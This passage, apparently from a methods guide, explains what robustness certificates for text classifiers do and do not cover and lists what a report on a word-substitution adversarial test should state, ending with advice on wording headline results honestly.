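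A certificate covers only the replacements on its list, so it doesn't cover a reordered sentence or an unlisted synonym. If the list includes a replacement that changes the meaning, the certificate can also guarantee that the classifier's decision stays the same when it should change, as when "pear" replaces "apple" in an entailment task.

### What a test report must state

A reader should be able to repeat the test and to see which conclusions it can't support. The report should state:

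- **The classifier:** its version, the date of the test, its accuracy on the original texts, and whether the search received scores or only labels.
- **The texts:** where they came from, how many there were, how the tester chose them, and their typical length.
- **The search space:** the permitted edits, the source of the replacements, and every constraint with its threshold.
- **The search:** the method and its settings, the software version, the query budget, the stopping rule and the random seeds.
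- **The raw result:** the number of texts attacked and flipped, accuracy under attack, the spread between seeds, and the average number of queries with failed searches included.
- **The human check:** how many flips people read, who they were, what they saw, what they had to decide and how often they agreed.
- **The corrected result:** the success rate on valid flips, with its uncertainty, and some examples of both valid and invalid flips.
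- **The failures:** how many there were, what happened to them with a larger budget or a different search, and the upper bound if there were no flips.
- **The scores:** whether single-word edits changed them visibly, and whether rescaling them or ignoring them produced more flips.
- **Any guarantee:** the exact set of replacements it covers, and whether it applies to the deployed classifier or to a modified version.

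The headline should name the search as well as the result, because no search can support a claim like "The classifier is 80% robust." A search can support a headline like "With WordNet synonyms and at most 500 queries per text, a width-8 beam search found valid flips for 20 of 100 correctly classified reviews."
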